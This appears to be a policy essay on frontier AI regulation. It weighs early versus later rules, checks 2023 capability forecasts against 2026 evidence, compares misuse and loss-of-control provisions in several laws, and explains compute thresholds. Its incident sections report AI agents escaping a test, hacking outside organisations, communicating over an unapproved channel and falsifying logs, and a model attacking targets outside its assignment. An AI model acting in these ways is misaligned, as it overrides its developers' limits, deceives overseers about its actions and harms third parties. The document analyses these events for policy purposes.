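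The safeguards also have to be ready in time, which is harder to ensure for vaccines than for limits on access to a model. Once a model has the ability being tested for, its developer owns something valuable and has a strong reason to dispute the test. A law is harder to back out of than a voluntary promise, although companies can still lobby to change it.

A sunset clause, like the one in a 2026 federal draft, ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It addresses the fear that governments never give up authority, and it makes legislators look at the evidence again, but it also lets opponents end the law by blocking the renewal vote. Suppose that in the example, with q at 0.7, a sunset clause completely cancelled the effect of the backlash and raised the value of the early law from 29.5 to 34. The clause would still be worth including only if the chance of the law lapsing before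 the danger arrived was below about 12%. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting detailed requirements expire but keeping the regulator and the reporting duties.

Another option is to let a regulator change a threshold without a new vote. Parson recommended that governments acting under deep uncertainty be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as they learn. He wanted to give expert bodies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies a rule covers. He admitted that this would move power away from elected legislators. It would also give whoever runs the regulator a lot of discretion. An administration that dislikes a rule could raise the threshold until the rule covers nobody, and one that dislikes a particular company could lower it to bring that company under the rule.

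Insurance might adjust without any official deciding that it should. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurers can change their prices and safety requirements as they become more confident about the size of a risk. But he also describes insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged box-ticking. For frontier AI he proposes a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks and encourages a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by the companies it insures. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund the research. One difficulty with his plan is that insurers usually learn from claims, and catastrophes should produce very few.

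The EU's AI Act relies partly on regulatory sandboxes, in which a company trains and tests a system under official supervision before putting it on the market. Officials can stop the trial if serious problems appear, and a company that keeps to the agreed plan does not face fines. Eguiluz and colleagues see this as a way to act early while staying flexible. A sandbox makes some mistakes quick to find and easy to fix, as Collingridge wanted. But it is better suited to finding faults in a product than the effects of widespread use. It would not have revealed the harm cars did to air quality, for example, because that took millions of cars.

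Transparency rules address the information problem most directly. If developers have to report test results and serious incidents, legislators can learn about the technology while it is still fairly easy to change. Casper and his co-authors proposed this remedy in the dispute over evidence. A mistaken reporting duty costs little and is easy to repeal, so it meets Collingridge's test better than most alternatives. In the example, reporting would make later rules more effective or let legislators write them sooner. But it prevents little harm by itself, and it is of little use unless the government employs people who can understand the reports and notice what companies have left out.

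Better information may not lead to action, either. Parson notes that scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and that its potential importance was clear two or three decades before governments took it up. Chesterman thinks major changes to international institutions require a crisis, though he acknowledges that governments sometimes act quickly, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. If national legislators also wait for a crisis, transparency will help them write a better law afterwards but will not lead them to write it sooner.

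## Whether AI progress from 2024 to 2026 bore out the urgency of 2023

In the invented example, the choice between acting and waiting depended heavily on whether the danger would arrive before legislators knew enough to write good rules. Advocates made forecasts about this in 2023, and by November 2026 enough time had passed to check many of them.

The 2023 case for acting quickly combined three claims: that AI would improve fast, that particular harms were near, and that rules written at the time would reduce those harms. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an advocate could have been right about how fast AI would improve and still have proposed a useless law.

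### What advocates forecast

On 25 July 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Amodei and from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, divided AI progress into three factors. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, the chips doubled in speed every one or two years, and training methods became about twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates multiply to growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. He told senators to make policy for the technology they would face in two to three years.

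Amodei's most specific warning was about biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, without appropriate safeguards, models would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years.

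IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's prediction without that condition. But AI companies did add safeguards, so the lack of an attack by July 2026 does not show that he was wrong. Only tests of the models without their safeguards could show that.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio said he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades. He believed that AI still lacked some of what reasoning requires, but that researchers could be close to a breakthrough. He thought loss of control might emerge "in as little as a few years".

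Anderljung and colleagues were more guarded. Their main uncertainties included when dangerous capabilities would arrive, and they admitted they were not even sure what existing systems could do.

Nearly all these forecasts use "could" or "may", which makes them hard to refute. The verdicts in this table are based on a stricter reading of each forecast, as a claim that the event was fairly likely in the period given.

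| Forecast | Source and date | What had happened by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may be radically different in two to three years | Amodei, 25 July 2023 | The software tasks that the best models complete half the time grew from four minutes of human work to about a week | Right |
| Researchers could be close to a breakthrough in reasoning | Bengio, 25 July 2023 | OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024 | Right |
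| Rivals match or beat new models within one to two years | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | By one estimate, public models trailed the best by a few months at most | Right, and it happened faster |
| The next generation of models could threaten public safety | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | No known catastrophe, but a model's hacking ability caused alarm in April 2026 | Too early, then right about hacking |
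| AI may also be open to misuse in hacking, chemistry and nuclear technology | Amodei, 25 July 2023 | OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity | Right about hacking, unproven for the others |
| Without safeguards, AI may supply every missing step towards a biological weapon in two to three years | Amodei, 25 July 2023 | Models of mid-2025 did not help novices in a trial, but Anthropic thought a 2026 model could help well-resourced attackers | Not shown |
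| Loss of control could emerge in as little as a few years | Bengio, 25 July 2023 | OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked at least two companies | Early signs |
| Human-level AI may come within a few years to a couple of decades | Bengio, 25 July 2023 | Forecasters still disagree by decades | Too soon to tell |

### How fast the models improved

METR, a research group in Berkeley, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes 50% of the time.

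Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. The figure rose to 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to 40 hours is a 600-fold increase, or one doubling about every four and a half months.

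The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch scores GPT-4 at about 126, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, the 40-point gain would be eight doublings, close to the nine or so in METR's own data. The agreement is reassuring, but the rule comes from models that METR had tested, so the two measures are not independent.

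These numbers are rough estimates. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, or from less than twice GPT-5's estimate to about 20 times it. The interval was so wide because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few tasks that could show the upper limit of its ability. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, so the earlier part of the trend is more reliable.

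Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, that no task requires working with anyone else, and that mistakes are rarely punished. He also thinks METR used times from too few people, and that those people were too much like its own staff. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that success at programming is not general intelligence.

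These objections affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth, provided that the bias stayed about the same. But the bias may have changed, because companies have increasingly trained models by reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check, and METR mostly used tasks with answers of that kind.

Naam has the most striking evidence of a gap. In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish how often its models succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and Google followed with a similar chart. Naam calculates from these figures that OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. An expert in the field might need only a tenth as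 long, but that would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers choose and describe their tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's published number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nobody knows exactly how large that adjustment should be. But his figures give good reason to doubt that a model with a one-week time horizon can replace a researcher for a week.

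METR's own tests of judgement support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In an earlier experiment, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already spent two years optimising. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that human work on this cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no gains that held up when checked. The best model, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5% on a budget of up to $10,000.

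After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, however, METR reported on 5 November that progress inside the company had sped up. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

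The growth in the scores is better established than its cause. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including much of the evidence METR had found most persuasive, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The scores cover work that is easy to measure, and the other evidence shows that AI also does best on such work.

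Even on a sceptical reading, progress was very fast. Rodriguez recalls that in late 2023 Claude could not look at a photo or search the web. A senator who believed Amodei's extrapolation would have been much better prepared for 2026 than one who expected chatbots to stay roughly as they were.

### Hacking came first

Amodei focused his 2023 warning on biology and said only that he suspected similar misuse might be possible with hacking. Anderljung and colleagues named hacking as a danger but added in a footnote that finding software flaws might help defenders more than attackers. Yet hacking was the first of the dangers they named to become real enough to alarm governments, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

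In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also claimed a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Because of the "Critical" rating, OpenAI limited who could use the model's full hacking abilities, which makes it less likely that the rating was just for publicity.

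The British government's tests are useful here because OpenAI did not grade them. UK AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. It did so without being asked, against targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

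OpenAI's own test, by contrast, made the newer model look safer. The company had designed it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, to find out whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time. OpenAI reported that Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks and conditions, so both results may be correct.

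The forecast about hacking ability came true in under three years. The harm so far has been much smaller than one might expect from that ability, partly because Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. The 2023 warnings were about catastrophic harm, and no cyberattack had caused such harm by November 2026.

### Biology remains unsettled

A randomised trial published in February 2026 is the best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. It divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that could not. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the other group, or four people compared with five if the groups were about equal in size.

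So few participants succeeded that the trial cannot rule out that AI helped them a little or hindered them. But it is evidence against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could make most beginners competent in the laboratory. Amodei's forecast was for two to three years ahead, a window that began in July 2025, about when companies were releasing the models used in the trial.

Anthropic's findings from June 2026 sound more worrying. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

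These findings are compatible with the trial. The models were about a year apart, which is a long time at the rate described above. The trial also studied novices, while Anthropic was worried about attackers with money and, presumably, trained staff. A novice with excellent instructions may still contaminate the sample, whereas an expert who is already skilled in the lab may need only the missing piece of knowledge. o3's high score on the virology questions likewise reflects knowledge, which may not be enough to carry out the work.

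The trial is also stronger evidence than Anthropic's threshold findings. Researchers in the trial measured what people achieved at the bench, while the threshold findings are a company's judgement about its own model, based on tests the public cannot repeat. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the question that matters most for Amodei's forecast is still open.

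Amodei did not claim to have been proved right. In June 2026, almost three years after his testimony, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking. He also thought severe biological risks might be harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But a biologist told in 2023 to expect the danger by 2026 at the latest could fairly complain that the date had slipped.

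### The case against urgency

Models as good as GPT-4 have been free to download since 2024, and the catastrophe that some people feared from them did not happen. Bengio had told the Senate that non-experts had already coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens. If he meant that such models were dangerous in themselves, they have done less harm than he feared. A rule keeping models of that level from the public would have greatly hindered researchers and small companies and probably prevented little harm.

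This is weaker evidence against the 2023 white paper, which focused on the risks of the next generation of models rather than those already in use. But models improved for almost three years before one alarmed governments. Regulators who had started with the very next generation would have had to run a demanding regime for years before it found anything alarming, though their staff would have gained practice.

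The people who build the models are often the ones who assess their danger. Anthropic decided whether its own models had crossed its own biological threshold, and OpenAI gave itself the "Critical" rating. Some of the evidence for acceleration is staff opinion. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and if the figure held for the company's research as a whole, one would expect progress to have more than doubled.

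Forecasters also remain far apart. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI, which it defined differently. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic report put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

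Different definitions explain some of this disagreement, but people also interpret the same data differently. Naam and Zvi both compared recent results with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress published in 2025. Zvi, who looked at how fast a company's benchmark scores rise, thought the acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, who looked at how much work a researcher can safely hand over to AI, found that the scenario had overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could handle by a factor of more than 100. Zvi's measure is the better guide to the next few years if skill at checkable tasks soon carries over to research judgement; otherwise, Naam's is.

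Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Zvi reports that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This doesn't prove that forecasts of long timelines are wrong, because AI may keep beating benchmarks while the economy changes slowly.

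### Whether the rules would have helped

Fast progress can make a rule both urgent and outdated, so progress alone cannot show that the rules of 2023 would have worked. Whether they would have worked depends on what each law would have changed.

In July 2023, Amodei recommended that Congress require new models to pass rigorous safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, starting with tests for biology, hacking and radiological materials. He suggested that NIST, the federal agency for measurement standards, oversee the process, and accepted that the requirements might slow AI development substantially. His proposal was much stricter than the transparency laws that his 2026 essay described as the right approach for those years.

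On hacking, such a law might have made little difference to Mythos, because Anthropic held the model back without one. It could have mattered a great deal if a less careful company had built a similar model first. On biology, the law would have required every American developer to do what Anthropic says it had already begun doing voluntarily. But Amodei also warned that bad actors could steal a model, train their own or adapt an open one. A test before release would stop none of these unless it also kept dangerous weights from being published or stolen.

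It is harder to say whether the tests would have found the problem. In the same testimony, Amodei called the science of testing AI systems immature and said it was not easy to learn everything bad a system can do without releasing it widely. He did want tests of whether a model could escape control, and a non-profit was already trying to develop some. But OpenAI designed its test for models that exceed their authorised targets only after its agents had done so. Tests with a pass mark set in 2023 would probably have measured other things, and a company that passed them might have felt safer than it was.

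Amodei's other request, for public money to improve measurement, looks better in hindsight. Three more years of well-funded research might have produced tests that outsiders could run and trust. But the research might also have achieved less than hoped. METR has worked on this problem throughout, and it reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

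A disclosure law would have needed less foresight than a law aimed at a particular risk, because legislators in 2023 could have written it without guessing whether hacking or biology would come first. It could have required companies to publish the kind of detailed data on real tasks that OpenAI has released and that Naam complains Anthropic has not. Without that data, it is hard to tell whether his low figures or METR's high ones better describe Anthropic, which claims to be moving fastest.

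## Misuse and loss of control in the 2023 proposals

Any law that goes beyond disclosure has to name the dangers it is meant to prevent. Two accounts of the dangers behind the early proposals conflict, and neither fits the documents well. Some technology executives dismissed the fears behind SB 1047 as "science fiction", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which makes it sound like a bill about runaway machines. But CSIS found that loss of control entered American state bills only a year later, with SB 53.

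Biological attacks and cyberattacks are kinds of damage, whereas misuse and loss of control differ in who decides to cause it. A cyberattack is misuse if a criminal directs the model, and loss of control if the model attacks someone its operators never meant it to attack. A government can therefore take hacking very seriously and still prepare for only one of these cases.

### What the documents cover

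Anderljung and colleagues covered both misuse and loss of control in their July 2023 white paper. They asked developers to assess which dangerous capabilities a model has and how controllable it is, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. The assessment of control would include whether the model could deceive its evaluators to escape oversight.

But they expected control to be harder to test, and most of their detail concerns dangerous skills. They illustrated each of their four levels of risk with an imagined AI system, and all four examples involve biology. The safest is a chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions. The most dangerous is an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and order its manufacture without help. This assistant would be dangerous with or without a malicious user, though the paper does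 not discuss this at length.

President Biden's executive order, in the Federal Register (2023), applies to what it calls dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that are very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to be. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
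- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

The third example is loss of control, in almost the same words as the white paper.

The rest of the order treated the three differently. Biden told NIST to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities, giving only cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. He told the Department of Energy to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats, as well as threats to energy security and critical infrastructure. Neither instruction mentions models that evade control. The order also required developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences to report once training passed 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

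One reporting duty did cover loss of control. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, developers had to give the government the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. The last of these clearly concerns a model acting by itself. But developers didn't have to run the tests, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The same was true of biology, except that the government was building its own tests in that area.

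The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives misuse and loss of control equal weight. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and they were especially concerned about such risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. A disaster in either field could therefore have either cause. None of the other documents makes this point as clearly, but the declaration was not binding. The signatories resolved to study the risks and develop their own policies, and they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harm.

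The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came out of the same debate and went furthest on loss of control. Its opening findings mention only weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, but its list of critical harms also includes mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A court could apply this definition without determining the model's goal. It would cover an AI agent used by a criminal as well as one that had escaped its developer's control.

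The bill's main duties applied to every critical harm. Developers had to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent the harms, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Two other duties dealt directly with loss of control. Before training a model, developers had to be able to shut it down completely. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

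| Document | Biological risk | Cyber risk | Loss of control | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, July 2023 | Named, and used to illustrate every risk level | Named | Named, with a separate assessment of control | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Named, with government tests and a lower reporting threshold | Named, with government tests | Named, without government tests | Report results of tests, including any on self-replication |
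| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | A field of special concern | A field of special concern | Named beside misuse | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties from a weapon | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Crimes by a model under limited oversight | Would have required protocols, audits, shutdown and incident reports |

### Whether SB 53 came first

CSIS's finding depends on how one classifies crimes by a poorly supervised model. CSIS lists these crimes as a separate risk that all the American bills cover, and treats loss of control as a risk that SB 53 added. SB 53 did add new wording. According to *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". SB 1047's list of harms does not include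 this.

But a model that commits serious crimes nobody asked for is out of control in the ordinary sense, and legislators had discussed that danger in 2024. In June of that year, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), quoted a warning by current and former AI company employees about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction", and called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that risk. Later amendments widened the bill's entry on crimes from serious or violent felonies to any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. So it is more accurate to say that SB 53 was the first state bill to make evasion of control a separate category.

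Legislators gave loss of control its own entry in state law only after dropping the shutdown requirement, the duty that addressed it most directly. CSIS reports that this requirement was one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it.

On hacking, at least, the law had also shifted from the human attacker towards the model before the incidents of 2026. SB 1047 covered a large attack on infrastructure whether the model carried it out or gave a person precise instructions for it. SB 53, by the committee's account, covers a cyberattack when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight.

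### Why misuse got more attention

Governments already employed people to deal with weapons and hackers. The Center for a New American Security's notes on Biden's order (CNAS, 2023) described the three examples as potential national security risks. The Department of Energy had long experience with nuclear threats, and Biden told it to use existing solutions where possible, but no department had similar experience with software that deceives its makers.

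The same outlook explains why the order's definition covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out that companies often train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can easily train these refusals away. He was thinking of somebody tampering with a model, a problem that security officials understand.

Misuse was also easier to measure than loss of control. An evaluator can ask a model about laboratory work and compare its answers with an expert's, or with what anybody can find online. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to call a capability dangerous only if it significantly increased the risk of harm beyond what people could do without the model, which gives the evaluator a baseline. Loss of control has no similar baseline. Researchers in 2023 also already knew that models can behave differently in testing and in real use, and a model able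 to deceive its developer could invalidate a test by behaving well until it was over.

The evidence for misuse also sounded firmer than the evidence for loss of control. In its footnotes, the white paper cited a drug-discovery system that had identified over 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including some known chemical weapons. In support of its concern about hacking, it noted that AI was already helping people write and debug code. On deception, it said only that it was unclear whether models would develop that way and that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. The chemical example was less relevant than it looked, because the system was a specialised model of the kind excluded by the paper's own definition of frontier AI, but it described something a computer had already done.

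Advocates also had political reasons to emphasise weapons. Leicht called AI-designed pathogens an "attractive political hook", and a politician who remembers COVID does not need to imagine a new kind of danger. Still, this emphasis did not protect SB 1047. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom in 2024 calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", although weapons were the only danger its findings mentioned. If opponents were going to call the dangers hypothetical anyway, advocates gained less from playing down loss of control than they may have hoped.

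### What the emphasis may have cost

One criticism is that governments built tests and hired staff for the wrong risk. The executive order gives this some support, since it required the Department of Energy to develop its tools "solely" for guarding against the threats the order listed. But the order's wording cannot show how officials spent their time. Only budgets and staff numbers for each risk could show how much work on loss of control the government gave up.

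The criticism is also stronger for biology than for hacking, because a test of a model's hacking skill is useful whether a person or the model itself might direct the attack. At least one public body, UK AISI, learned to look for unwanted behaviour, as its tests of GPT-6 Astra show.

Others complain that governments let companies decide what to do about loss of control. Under Biden's order, developers could choose whether to test for self-replication, and no American law adopted the controllability tests proposed in the white paper. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

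These are guesses by people who regret the veto. Annual audits would have begun only months before the incidents of July 2026, and Brundage had found few qualified auditors even then. An auditor would have checked whether a developer was following its own protocol, which would have helped only if the protocol included serious precautions against escape. But the complaint about discretion applies to any system in which a company decides what to test, where to run the test and whom to tell about the result, whether or not SB 1047 was a good bill.

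### What happened in 2026

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out only four days later, on 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August.

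OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, which describes the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents used means OpenAI had not approved to pursue a goal it had given them.

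Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their findings are therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour but provide little evidence about whether the company could have stopped it sooner.

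On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. It reported that the tests had been set up wrongly and that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

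Mission Local reports that Meta also disclosed that its systems had accessed other organisations' computers without authorisation. It adds that Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

The known victims were organisations whose computers or websites the agents entered or took over. None of these accounts mentions deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. The harm was small by the standards of the 2023 warnings, though that doesn't settle whether any law covered it.

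UK AISI's tests of Astra used only simulated targets, so they harmed nobody. They are still valuable evidence because AISI counted every run, including those in which nothing went wrong, and could therefore report that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in about three runs out of ten. The companies' disclosures don't show how many tests ended harmlessly, so outsiders cannot tell whether escapes were common or extremely rare. However, AISI tested Astra without its hacking filters, so the rate may not apply to the product that customers use.

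### The right field or the wrong attacker

Every one of these incidents was a hack, which is good evidence that governments were right to focus on cyber risk. An agent that cannot break into computers will usually stay where its developer puts it, however badly it behaves. Biden's order had warned of models that could automatically find and exploit software flaws, and that ability made the July agents dangerous to an unrelated company. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that better-defended computers would also help against any attacker, human or not.

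The misuse precautions may also have worked. No catastrophic attack followed the restricted release of Mythos, and if the restriction helped prevent one, that counts in favour of the emphasis on misuse. The list of known incidents does not show that models are more dangerous than criminals, because AI companies published reports about their own agents, while criminals who use AI do not usually announce it.

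Even so, measures against misuse would have done little in July. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, checking customers' identities and limiting who can use a model all guard against threats from users. OpenAI's agents had no outside user and were running on the company's own computers, on a task its staff had set. Restricting access to Mythos kept strangers from using it, but Anthropic itself was running Mythos 5 when the model's malicious software reached other people's systems.

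The older assumption persisted in Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary reviews, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools. The order also told the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting cybercrime that people commit with AI. Weeks later, about 700 AI agents attacked a company without any criminal directing them. Investigating the developer is a different task from catching a hacker, but prosecutors can still do it, and California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

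A sceptic could call all of these incidents laboratory accidents. The companies were deliberately testing their models' ability to hack, and a model that attacks a real network because somebody set up the test wrongly may be doing roughly what its instructions said. This is a strong objection to treating Anthropic's cases as models escaping control. It is weaker against OpenAI's cases, because those agents got out by themselves, communicated through an unapproved channel and falsified records. None of this shows that the agents had ambitions of their own, but they did harm by acting against OpenAI's intentions, which is enough to count as loss of control.

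In practice, the two readings differ largely in how a developer responds when a model scores high on a hacking test. A developer worried only about misuse restricts who can use the model and keeps testing it as before. If the model itself might be the attacker, the developer also has reason to isolate and monitor the next test more closely. The same test can serve both purposes, so officials who had learned to measure hacking ability in 2023 would not have wasted their time.

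Anderljung and colleagues had recognized part of this. They wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities should be safe to perform, if necessary in isolated or simulated environments, and they considered licensing the development of models partly because companies use them internally before release. SB 1047 paid attention to autonomous models but was narrower on this point. It would have forbidden a developer to use a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for training and reasonable evaluation.

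## Computing power as the trigger for regulation

A law that requires AI developers to look for dangers has to say which developers it covers. Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both used a compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, usually counted as floating-point operations (FLOP). The order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the Act at 10^25.

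Nobody thought models suddenly became dangerous at either number. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had singled out 10^26, and that SB 1047's supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. In an appendix to their 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they were not yet confident in any definition precise enough for a law.

### How to estimate training compute

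For a language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters and is trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. Training on about 11% more tokens would bring it to the threshold.

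The threshold is set in total operations, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Training the example model would take 20,000 of these chips more than five months, even if they ran at that speed throughout.

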